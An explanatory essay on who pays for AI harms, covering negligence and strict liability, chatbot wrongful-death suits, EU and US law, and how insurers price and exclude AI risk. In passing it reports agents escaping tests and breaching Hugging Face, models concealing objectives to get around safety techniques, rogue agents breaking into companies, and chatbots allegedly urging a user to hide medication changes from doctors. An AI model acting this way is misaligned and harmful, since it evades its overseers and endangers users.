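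Product liability falls between the two. A company that sells a defective product is liable for the injuries the defect causes, and American law recognizes defects in manufacture, design and warnings. If one car leaves the factory with a cracked brake, its maker is liable even if its inspections were excellent. This rule about manufacturing defects rarely helps victims of AI, because a faulty model usually works as its developer built it. Victims therefore have to challenge the model's design or its warnings.

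To prove a design defect, claimants in many states must show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which is close to proving negligence. Some states, including California, also let certain claimants argue that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A claim about warnings usually depends on what the company knew or should have known.

A murder-suicide in Connecticut shows how specific that knowledge may have to be. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Representatives of both estates are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT fed his delusions. In April 2026, a federal judge let the suit over Soelberg's death continue alongside the state suit over his mother's. The judge reasoned partly that what OpenAI knew about the risk of self-harm may have differed from what it knew about the risk of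 harm to others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*. A developer that knew its chatbot endangered some users might still deny knowing that it endangered their families.

Liability also depends on the kind of loss. Courts readily award damages for death, injury and property damage, but they are reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial losses. If an AI agent took down a payment network, shops that lost a day's sales would usually have no claim in negligence.

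### The Hand formula

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand set out the best-known test for negligence, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody on board. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution when

B < P × L

Skipping a precaution is negligent if the precaution costs less than the expected loss it would prevent, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a safeguard would remove a 1% chance of a $500 million loss, which is an expected loss of $5 million. If the safeguard costs $2 million, skipping it is negligent. The developer would save $2 million but pay $5 million in damages on average, so it should buy the safeguard. If the safeguard costs $6 million, skipping it is not negligent, and the victims bear any loss.

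| Situation when the $500 million loss occurs | Damages under negligence | Damages under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| The developer skipped a $2 million safeguard | $500 million | $500 million |
| The developer skipped a $6 million safeguard | Nothing | $500 million |
| Nobody knew of a safeguard that would have worked | Nothing | $500 million |

If courts made no mistakes, negligence law would therefore set s at one for harms that a cheap enough precaution would have prevented, and at zero for all others. Strict liability wouldn't make the developer buy the $6 million safeguard either, since paying the damages would be cheaper on average. But it would add $5 million to the expected cost of releasing the model.

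That extra cost can strongly affect how much of a dangerous activity a company does. Steven Shavell pointed out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that a company liable only for negligence can ignore the risk that remains after it takes reasonable care, so it has no reason to do less of the activity. An AI developer could do less by running fewer unsupervised agents or releasing a new model later.

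Judges and juries seldom do this arithmetic. They ask what a reasonable company would have done, and they often look at its competitors for an answer. That could be a problem if all the developers omit the same safeguard. In 1932, Hand held the owners of two tugs liable for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs carried them. He said that a whole industry might be too slow to adopt a precaution. A court could treat AI developers the same way, but a claimant would rather be able to point to a rival that had the safeguard.

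### When nobody knew how to prevent the harm

The last row of the table is the most worrying for AI, because developers release models that they don't fully know how to control. Under negligence, a developer owes nothing for a harm that no known precaution would have prevented, however large it is. Negligence also gives developers little reason to look for new precautions, since they would have a duty to use any they found that cost less than P × L.

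Claimants try to get round this by finding a precaution the developer did know about. Bowen Wan, an Amazon engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after coming off her seizure medication. Her parents allege that ChatGPT planned the reduction over about 25 days and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their main argument is based on OpenAI's published rules for its models, which forbid reproducing copyrighted text whatever the user asks but give less authority to the guidance on regulated medical advice. The parents argue in their complaint that "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed." OpenAI calls the case heartbreaking and points out that it has since withdrawn the model.

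The breach of Hugging Face would probably not fall into the gap either, because OpenAI could have kept its tests switched off until it understood how the agents had got out the first time, which required no scientific discovery. Delaying a release is likewise always an available precaution, but a claimant who relied on it would have to persuade a court that the delay would have cost less than the expected harm. Courts are also more used to judging how a company did something than whether it should have done it at all.

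Negligence law could be harder to apply to some future harms. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well it controls them. If a model passed the best available tests and then caused harm, Anthropic could argue that it had taken all reasonable care.

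But this kind of warning can also help a claimant, because it shows that the developer foresaw the danger. Anthropic tells prospective shareholders in its prospectus that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). Negligence law can therefore make it expensive for a company to investigate or discuss a danger that it doesn't intend to fix.

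### From developer to deployer to user

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted bereavement fares. It wrongly told him he could apply for the discount after his trip, and the airline refused to pay. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812. Whoever supplied the chatbot's technology wasn't part of the case.

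A deployer that has to pay can try to recover the money from its supplier, but usually under a contract that the supplier wrote. Such contracts often limit damages to the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose an accounting firm uses an AI agent that a software company built on a developer's model. The agent erases a client's records, causing a loss of $10 million, and the client recovers all of it from the accounting firm. The firm can recover only $500,000, its yearly fees to the software company, and the software company can recover only $200,000 from the developer. The developer therefore bears 2% of the loss, even if its model was entirely to blame.

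An indemnity from the developer can reverse this. Large developers often indemnify business customers against copyright claims but are much less willing to cover everything an agent might do. Their terms may also require the customer to indemnify the developer for claims arising from the customer's own product. If the two sides bargain smoothly, fees will offset much of this anyway, as in Tsoy's model of travel agencies.

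But contracts bind only the parties to them. If the agent had erased a stranger's records, the cap on the developer's liability to the software company wouldn't have stopped the stranger from suing the developer. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that even against its own customers, its caps may not be "enforceable or adequate" for claims about autonomous agents, Free Press Journal reports, citing a Reuters article. Some of its agents have deep access to customers' systems and work for days with little supervision, and it may be impossible to undo a deletion or a payment.

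Anthropic also says the law is unsettled. Courts haven't decided whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, whether to treat AI systems like online platforms, or when an agent can bind its user to a contract. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, rejects the idea that agents "break loose" on their own. He suggested that the developers or users who instruct them would be liable, but he also asked whether an innocent user should pay for a result nobody could foresee.

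In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley sued the supplier of hiring software instead of the employers that used it. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and that the software discriminated against him. Workday replied that it wasn't the employer. In 2024, a federal judge in California let him pursue the claim that Workday was legally the employers' agent because they had handed over part of their hiring to it. A year later, she let other applicants over 40 join the age discrimination claim. If the theory succeeds at trial, a supplier could be liable for decisions made with its software at thousands of companies, each of which would have lost little if held liable on its own.

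Cause is often the hardest thing to prove in a chain like this. The developer can blame the software company's instructions, the software company can blame the model, and both can blame the user. Claimants may not have the conversation logs or know which version of the model was running at the time. Even with complete logs, nobody can show for certain what a person would have done if the chatbot had answered differently. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, but claimants still have to prove the rest of their case.

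### The defences so far

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in 2025. His parents allege in *Raine v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him detailed instructions. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and blames his "improper use" of it, citing terms of service that prohibit asking for advice about suicide. The company also says that he had suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT and that people around him ignored his cries for help.

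The terms-of-service defence has limits. A company that knows people often break a rule can foresee the harm that follows, and courts are wary of holding minors to contracts. Users also can't sign away other people's rights, so the terms Soelberg accepted when he used ChatGPT don't waive the rights of his mother, Suzanne Adams. Disclaimers can still help a developer. In 2025, a Georgia court dismissed a defamation suit by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. It did so partly because OpenAI warned users about errors and the journalist who saw the accusation hadn't believed it.

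Developers have also argued that the First Amendment to the US constitution protects chatbot answers as speech. Character Technologies used this defence in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after becoming attached to one of its chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida said she wasn't prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage, and allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed. The company and Google, which the mother had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026 for an undisclosed sum, so no higher court reviewed either ruling.

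OpenAI has asked a court to dismiss three of the suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A victim's widow replies that free speech can't shield the company (Capriel 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If OpenAI wins on the first argument, developers would pay for very little of the harm from criminal misuse, even when they could easily have prevented it.

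Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law, protects online platforms from liability for content that someone else provides, so people usually can't sue Facebook over a user's post. OpenAI has invoked it in *Raine*, but a chatbot generates its own text, which makes the developer look much more like an author than a host. The same problem arises in *Wolf River Electric v. Google*. Google's AI summaries falsely stated that Minnesota's attorney general was suing Wolf River, a solar energy company. Wolf River says that customers cancelled contracts as a result, and it claims at least $110 million. Google can't easily blame another website for an accusation that its own system put together.

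Most of the claims about ChatGPT and mental health have not yet reached a trial that would test these defences. In early 2026, a California judge joined the first group, including *Raine* and the suit over Suzanne Adams's death, into one proceeding in San Francisco. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 cases and reports that the judge put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three later suits, filed in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old and two by people who say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. In another case, a man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* notes that prosecutors had dropped the charges against her for lack of evidence, so he may struggle to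 prove the crime, let alone ChatGPT's part in it.

A lawsuit can lead a developer to change its product long before a judgment. Thubron reports that OpenAI responded to the Raine suit by barring ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, but relaxed some other mental health restrictions a month later.

### What companies have paid

The largest award against the maker of an AI product for physical harm comes from *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019, a driver in Florida using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes under a driver's supervision, looked down for his phone. His car ran through a junction and hit two people standing beside a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, a jury valued their losses at $129 million and, despite the driver's carelessness, held Tesla responsible for 33%, or about $43 million. It added $200 million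 in punitive damages, which are meant to punish misconduct rather than compensate for it. Tesla's total of $243 million was nearly twice the whole loss, so a developer can have to pay for more than the harm done if a jury is angry enough.

Social media companies have also lost in court, mostly over how they designed their products, because suing over design helps plaintiffs avoid Section 230. In 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million to a young woman known as K.G.M., finding Meta and Google's YouTube liable for her addiction to their platforms. Meta then agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by almost every American state that it had deliberately designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Anadolu Agency's *What will change for teens after Meta’s landmark settlement?* reports that Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

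| Case | Harm | Sum | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Wrong advice about a discount | C$812 | Decided in 2024 |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | One death and one serious injury | $243 million | The trial judge upheld the verdict in 2026; Tesla has said it will appeal |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Undisclosed | Settled in 2026 |
| K.G.M.'s suit against Meta and Google | Addiction to social media | $6 million | Jury verdict in 2026 |
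| States' suits against Meta | Harm to teenagers' mental health | Up to $18 billion | Settled in 2026, subject to court approval |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Suicide of a 16-year-old | No award | Part of the San Francisco proceeding |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | False report of a lawsuit | At least $110 million claimed | Sent back to Minnesota's state courts; no award reported |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Alleged discrimination in hiring | No award | Allowed to proceed for a group of applicants |

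No public judgment in these cases has yet made a chatbot developer pay for a death. The sums from Tesla and Meta show what might happen, but cars and social networks differ from chatbots, and both companies faced years of litigation first.

Meta's settlement is also smaller than the $18 billion headline figure, because it guarantees only about $12.7 billion over ten years. If Meta pays this in equal yearly instalments and money earns 5% a year, it is worth about $9.8 billion today. Four of the states had been expected to seek nearly $200 billion in penalties. Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states* puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion and reports that its shares closed up about 1% on the day, so investors seem to have feared something worse.

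Outlook India's *Meta Agrees To Landmark $18 Billion Settlement With US States* reports that Meta will owe the remaining $5.3 billion only if TikTok and YouTube make comparable payments and they and Snap adopt measures such as daily time limits for minors. Teenagers have less reason to leave Meta's apps over time limits if TikTok has them too, so the clause addresses the fear that a careful company will lose its users to a careless one.

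### Why pirated books cost more

Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Relative to its size, Anthropic will pay far more for this than Tesla or Meta will pay for harm to people.

| Payment | Sum | Company's 2025 revenue | Sum as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, *Benavides* | $243 million | $95 billion | 0.3% |
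| Meta, guaranteed to the states | $1.27 billion a year for ten years | $201 billion | 0.6% a year |
| Anthropic, pirated books | $1.5 billion | $4.6 billion | 33% |

The figure for Anthropic's revenue comes from a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic grew so quickly that the settlement soon became smaller relative to its revenue. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. At that pace, the settlement would equal about 17 days of sales. Tesla's $243 million would equal less than two days of OpenAI's sales in September 2026.

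Damages for Anthropic's piracy of books were much easier to establish than damages for a death, though the piracy was hardly the worse harm. American copyright law lets owners of registered works claim between $750 and $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately copies, without proving that they lost any money. Records showed which files Anthropic had downloaded. About half a million works qualified, so at the top rate it could in theory have owed $75 billion. It settled for about $3,000 per book. The parents of a teenager who died have no comparable list and must prove what a chatbot did to their child's mind. Another family would have to prove this again for a different person.

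This may be why copyright has such a firm place in the rules that Wan's parents cite. A developer that faces a clear and very large bill for one kind of harm will build strict safeguards against it. But OpenAI may have had other reasons. A flat ban is easier to write for copied text than for medical advice, where useful and dangerous answers can look alike.

### The law in Europe and the United States

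The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the user installs it or uses it over the internet. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so the claimant doesn't need to describe a better design. The developer of an AI model built into someone else's product can be liable along with that product's maker, and neither can use a contract with the victim to avoid liability.

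The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant shows that this is likely.

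But the directive covers only some harms. Individuals can claim for death, injury and medically recognized psychological harm. They can also claim for damage to property, unless they use it only for work, and for the loss of data they don't use for work at all. The families in *Raine*, *Garcia* and *Benavides* suffered harms that it covers. Moffatt, Mobley and Wolf River lost money or opportunities, which the directive doesn't compensate. Hugging Face couldn't have used it either, because companies can't claim.

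In most member states, a developer also escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when the product was released. This leaves part of the gap in negligence law open. A developer would still be liable for a danger it knew about but did not know how to prevent, but possibly not for one that no test could have revealed.

A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made it easier to prove negligence claims about AI, including claims for harms that the product rules don't cover, such as discrimination. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of harms outside the product rules have to rely on each country's ordinary law.

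The United States has no federal law on liability for AI, so which harms developers pay for depends mostly on each state's courts, which apply rules they developed for cars, drugs and machinery. Recent state laws on the most capable models add little compensation. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, an amount OpenAI earned in about ten minutes in September 2026. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalties, and the law gives victims no new right to sue.

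### If the market works, is liability still needed?

Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that product liability may cost more than it is worth for many widely sold products. Companies already have reason to make these products safe because customers avoid dangerous ones and regulators set standards. Liability also compensates victims, but many have insurance that pays them anyway. Polinsky and Shavell weigh these modest benefits against the cost of litigation, estimating that lawyers and administration consume about a dollar for each dollar a victim receives.

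Their argument fits some AI products well. If a coding agent keeps deleting its buyer's files, the buyer can switch suppliers, so a lawsuit might only add legal fees. John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky disagreed with the general argument in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010), partly because they see the law as giving injured people a way to hold a company to account, which a fall in sales doesn't do.

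Market pressure also depends on information that lawsuits sometimes produce. General Motors sold cars for years with an ignition switch that could slip and cut the power to the airbags. The public learned about it in 2014, after an engineer working for a dead driver's family compared old and new switches and found that the company had quietly changed the part. Cars are widely sold and heavily regulated, so they are the type of product for which Polinsky and Shavell expect liability to add little. AI users are less able than drivers to judge safety, and they have fewer regulators checking it for them.

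People harmed by a product they didn't buy have no market protection. Benavides Leon didn't choose a Tesla, and Adams had no say in her son's conversations with ChatGPT. Shavell's 1980 analysis treats such people separately from customers and finds that, without liability, a seller has no financial reason to protect them. For them, the cost of litigation is a reason to create cheaper ways to claim compensation. A lawyer who is paid a third of the award may take a death claim worth millions, but not a claim over a $2,000 fraud that would cost $50,000 to trace to a particular model.

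## How do insurers price, exclude and control AI risk?

Insurers usually pay the damages that courts award. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites an estimate that liability insurers make 90% of all payments to victims under accident law. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. A company with liability insurance pays a yearly premium, and its insurer pays any damages up to a limit. The threat of a lawsuit then affects the company mainly through what its insurer charges, requires and excludes.

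### What goes into a premium

An insurer has to collect enough to pay claims, run its business and survive its own mistakes:

premium = expected loss + costs + margin for uncertainty

Suppose a retailer lets an AI agent issue refunds and handle customers' data, and wants a policy that pays up to $10 million. The insurer estimates a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount, so the expected loss is $100,000 a year. It adds $30,000 for commissions, staff and claims handling, and $20,000 because it must hold capital for bad years and may have misjudged the risk. The annual premium is $150,000, or 1.5% of the policy limit.

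Cyber insurance, which covers hacking and other computer failures, typically costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of the policy's limit, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might sell leading AI developers up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6% to 10% of the limit. An insurer that charges 10% either expects to lose the full amount about once a decade or, more likely, charges extra because it has little idea what losses to expect.

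A safeguard can lower the premium. If the retailer had an employee approve every large refund, the chance of a full claim might fall to 0.5%, and the insurer would expect to pay out $50,000 less a year. If the approvals cost $30,000 a year in staff time, a $50,000 discount would leave the retailer $20,000 ahead. Without the discount, it would lose $30,000. But the insurer also has to check that someone really approves the refunds. If checking costs $25,000 a year, the insurer can offer only $25,000 off, which is less than the approvals cost. The same check would cost little compared with a premium of several million dollars, which is one reason insurers examine large customers more closely than small ones.

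The 1% is the hardest number to estimate. Insurers normally use past claims, but Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports that there are few for AI. Lists of incidents don't make up for the missing claims. Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen found that recorded AI incidents and lawsuits grew by 29.7% to 62.2% a year, depending on which of four databases he used, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. He warns against treating these figures as estimates of losses, because they also reflect wider use of AI and changes in reporting.

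Insurers can partly make up for missing claims data by testing AI systems. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that sellers of AI policies often simulate how a system behaves and base the price on how often it makes errors. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, points out that an AI system is much cheaper to stress-test than a nuclear power plant. He adds that nuclear insurers had very little data, yet their estimate of one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation turned out to be roughly right, whereas a government report had estimated one per 20,000 years.

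Tests measure common errors better than rare ones, though. If an agent issues 30 wrong refunds in 10,000 trial conversations, the insurer has a usable estimate of how often that happens. If it never leaks the customer database in those conversations, the insurer can be fairly confident only that leaks happen less than once in 3,300 conversations. A retailer with a million conversations a year could still have 300 leaks.

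### When one fault triggers every claim

Insurance works because most customers don't have accidents in the same year. Suppose an insurer sells the retailer's policy to 1,000 companies. On average, ten of them claim each year and the insurer pays $100 million. If the claims are independent, the total usually stays close to that average, with a standard deviation of about $31 million. It would reach twice the average about once in 300 years.

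But if all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, one fault in it could trigger every claim at once, which insurers call a correlated loss. A 1% chance each year of losing $10 billion still averages out to $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes 67 years' worth of premiums in the other.

| Cause of the claims | Average yearly loss | Standard deviation | Bad year |
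|---|---|---|---|
| Separate faults | $100 million | $31 million | $200 million or more, once in 300 years |
| Nine-tenths separate, one-tenth shared | $100 million | About $320 million | $10 billion, once in 1,000 years |
| One shared fault | $100 million | About $1 billion | $10 billion, once in 100 years |

In the middle row, only a tenth of each company's risk comes from the common model, yet the insurer's results vary ten times as much as they would with separate faults. The margin for uncertainty has to grow with this variation, so a careful company pays more because of a danger that its own safeguards can't reduce.

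Past claims give insurers almost no warning of a shared fault. An insurer covering the risk in the bottom row has a 90% chance of having no claims in its first ten years. By then it would have collected $1.5 billion in premiums, and a rival could easily conclude that the coverage was overpriced and charge less.

An insurer could protect itself by spreading its policies over many models, but businesses buy mostly from a few developers. It could also charge customers less for using a model with fewer faults, which would give that model's developer a selling point. The simplest protection is to refuse to cover events in which one AI model or platform causes losses at many organizations. A Verisk executive told Reuters that some cyber insurers are discussing such exclusions. These would keep the insurers solvent by leaving their customers to bear losses that only the developer could have prevented.

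### Most cover is silent

The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is under "silent cover", meaning policies that don't mention AI, Hindustan Times reports. If the retailer's agent injures someone by giving dangerous advice about a product, an ordinary liability policy might pay because it doesn't exclude AI.

Silent cover is often broad. Courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the customer's favour, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses seen so far. But an insurer that hasn't thought about AI can't have charged for the risk or asked about safeguards, so the retailer is insured against its agent's mistakes and gets no discount for preventing them.

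### Exclusions on file and exclusions in use

Insurers that don't want their policies to cover AI by default can exclude it. Many American insurers use standard policy wording from Verisk, a data company, which introduced three optional generative AI exclusions in January 2026 for general liability insurance, the basic policy that protects a business against claims by outsiders. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest excludes claims for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third excludes bodily injury and property damage from separate policies on a company's products and finished work.

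All three Verisk exclusions define generative AI as a system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including computer code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. This definition seems to cover most AI agents, though Verisk is considering further exclusions written specifically for them.

The insurer Berkley wrote an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect executives, professional firms and the managers of benefit plans. It removes cover for claims arising from the use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". It applies even when the customer fails to notice that someone else's content came from AI. A consulting firm that passed on a supplier's report could lose its cover because the supplier had used a chatbot to write it.

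Few companies seem to have such exclusions in their policies yet. Insurers generally file new wording with state regulators before using it, so a filed exclusion may not be in use yet. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed in 49 states by mid-2026, but describes their rollout so far as limited. AIG and Chubb, two of the largest insurers, have the option to use Verisk's wording, and AIG said it adopts the standard forms automatically. In cyber insurance, exclusions that would affect a victim of an AI attack weren't yet common in late 2026, according to *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) by the British law firm Stewarts.

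The most dramatic claims about exclusions come from people who sell the alternatives. George Lewin-Smith, a co-founder of the AI insurer Testudo, told Independent Agent that 95% of insurers would use Verisk's exclusions immediately. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's view that most companies have lost cover for AI without knowing it. Her company, DLTASKOP, sells evidence to insurers that want to price AI risk. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's exclusions, said in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

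AI exclusions may still spread quickly as policies come up for renewal. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* predicts that they will reach most types of business insurance. Bloomberg Law warns that, for now, policyholders should worry more about existing exclusions for data loss, professional services or intellectual property, which insurers may use to reject claims involving AI.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, is trying to stop AI exclusions from spreading. In October 2026, the head of its broking business, Nick Studer, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would lead to more disputes. Marsh will advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer imposes an AI exclusion. Marsh represents buyers, so it wants broad cover, but it is also big enough to take a lot of business away from an insurer. Lam responds that without exclusions, insurers might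 refuse to insure some companies at all.

If Marsh succeeds, competition between insurers will keep AI covered, but insurers may not check it closely. An insurer that asked hard questions about a customer's AI agents could lose that customer to one that didn't.

### Cover for deployers, and much less for developers

Affirmative AI cover, which promises in words to pay for AI losses, is still a small business. These are some of the sellers:

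| Seller | What it offers |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | Cover for errors by AI models, up to $50 million |
| Armilla | Cover for risks such as underperforming models and false outputs |
| Testudo | Cover for businesses that use other companies' generative AI, including injury, defamation and leaked data |
| AIUC | Insurance for AI agents, combined with testing against AIUC's own standard |
| Cowbell | Cover for small and medium-sized American businesses using agents, available from January 2027 |

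Insurers can tailor cover closely to the ways AI agents fail. National Law Review reports that Cowbell's policy addresses agents that exceed their authority, act without a required approval, leak data or run up huge computing bills.

Other policies cover less than they appear to. Bloomberg Law found that some cover only a model listed in the policy and used for its listed purpose, while others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Nobody can fully explain a large language model, so that exclusion could remove most of the coverage the customer thought it had bought. Developers also update their models often, so a customer whose policy covers only a listed model could end up using a version that isn't covered.

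Insurers also differ in how much they inspect. A simulated test amounts to an outside audit, and buyers can tell from even a small policy that someone with money at stake has looked at the system. This is more persuasive than a certificate from an assessor that loses nothing if it is wrong. But Testudo promised customers cover without "invasive, time-consuming audits". Skipping audits makes a policy easier to sell but less likely to change how anyone uses AI.

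Testudo said before its launch that it wouldn't yet insure developers, or companies that modify a developer's model. Developers have ordinary business insurance, some of which would cover AI losses, but the amounts are small for companies of their size. Munich Re's $50 million is less than nine hours of OpenAI's sales in September 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reported in October 2025, citing the Financial Times, that OpenAI had found only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay over pirated books.

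Lewin-Smith says that the largest AI developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has an interest in talking up the shortage, but Anthropic has given investors a similar warning. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the company as saying that it may be unable to insure some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", and that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

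Insurance for deployers can still affect developers, because an insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the deployer's right to sue whoever caused the loss. Insurers have lawyers, money and records of many similar claims, so they are more formidable opponents than a single victim. But they are also bound by the limits in the deployer's contracts. If a retailer agreed that the developer would owe it no more than a year's fees, the retailer's insurer can't recover more than that either.

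### Who would pay for a rogue agent?

Stewarts expects a typical cyber policy to protect the victim of an attack like the Hugging Face breach, because it covers losses from unauthorized access whether the intruder is a person or a program. The policy could pay for the investigation, data restoration and lost business.

The company that ran the agents may find it harder to claim. Its own cyber policy doesn't automatically cover attacks on other people's systems. Insurance for professional errors generally pays only if the company did something wrong, and showing that an agent "went rogue" isn't enough to prove that. Many policies also exclude intentional acts. The agents' attack looked deliberate, but the company didn't intend it, and Stewarts argues that insurers shouldn't treat a machine's conduct as the company's intention. No court seems to have settled this question.

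The number of events a policy counts can matter as much as the damage. Suppose that an operator's agents break into 100 companies and cause $500,000 of damage at each. The operator's policy pays up to $20 million per event, after the operator pays the first $1 million. The insurer pays $20 million if the whole episode counts as one event, but nothing if it counts as 100, because each loss is then below $1 million. With ten losses of $5 million, the operator would do better if they counted as separate events. It could then recover $4 million on each, or $40 million in all, unless the policy also had a yearly cap.

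### Moral hazard

Insurance can make a company less careful because someone else pays for its losses. This is called *moral hazard*. Without insurance, the retailer would save $50,000 a year in expected losses by spending $30,000 on approvals. Once it has a policy with a flat premium, the approvals save it nothing.

Making the retailer pay part of each loss helps, but perhaps not enough. If it had to pay the first $2 million of a claim, halving the risk would save it $10,000, which is less than the approvals cost. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, two American law professors, say that such a deductible is the absence of insurance, so insurers deserve no credit for its effects. Trout replies that even a small deductible can change behaviour a good deal.

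There is evidence that insurance can increase or reduce harm. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that wider car insurance in the United States led to more traffic deaths. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found that costly leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20% when one state closed its public cleanup fund and tank owners had to buy private insurance. Private insurers charged more for old, leak-prone tanks, so owners replaced them. An inspector can find out a tank's age much more easily than an AI model's aims.

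### When can insurers act as regulators?

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, December 2025) explains when insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes. AIUC didn't fund the research, but the paper's conclusions suit the company, which wants insurers to police AI.

Insurance can help only if companies would otherwise take too little care. Trout sees little room for insurance to help with small accidents that hurt customers, because customers already punish the seller. He sees much more room with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, where competition, overconfidence and the temptation to rely on other companies' safety research push developers towards too little care.

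The insurer must also have enough at stake to make studying the risk worthwhile. Insurers told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. An insurer can sell small policies in a new market and learn from the claims. But if a disaster could ruin it, it has to study the danger in advance or stay out.

Preventing harm must also be cheaper than avoiding liability. An insurer saves the same amount whether its customer has no accident or wins the lawsuit. Trout therefore thinks insurance works best with strict liability, which leaves less to dispute in court. Negligence cases often depend on what competitors do, so an insurer wants every customer to meet the industry's standard. It has less reason to pay for research that would raise the standard, especially if it insures the whole industry.

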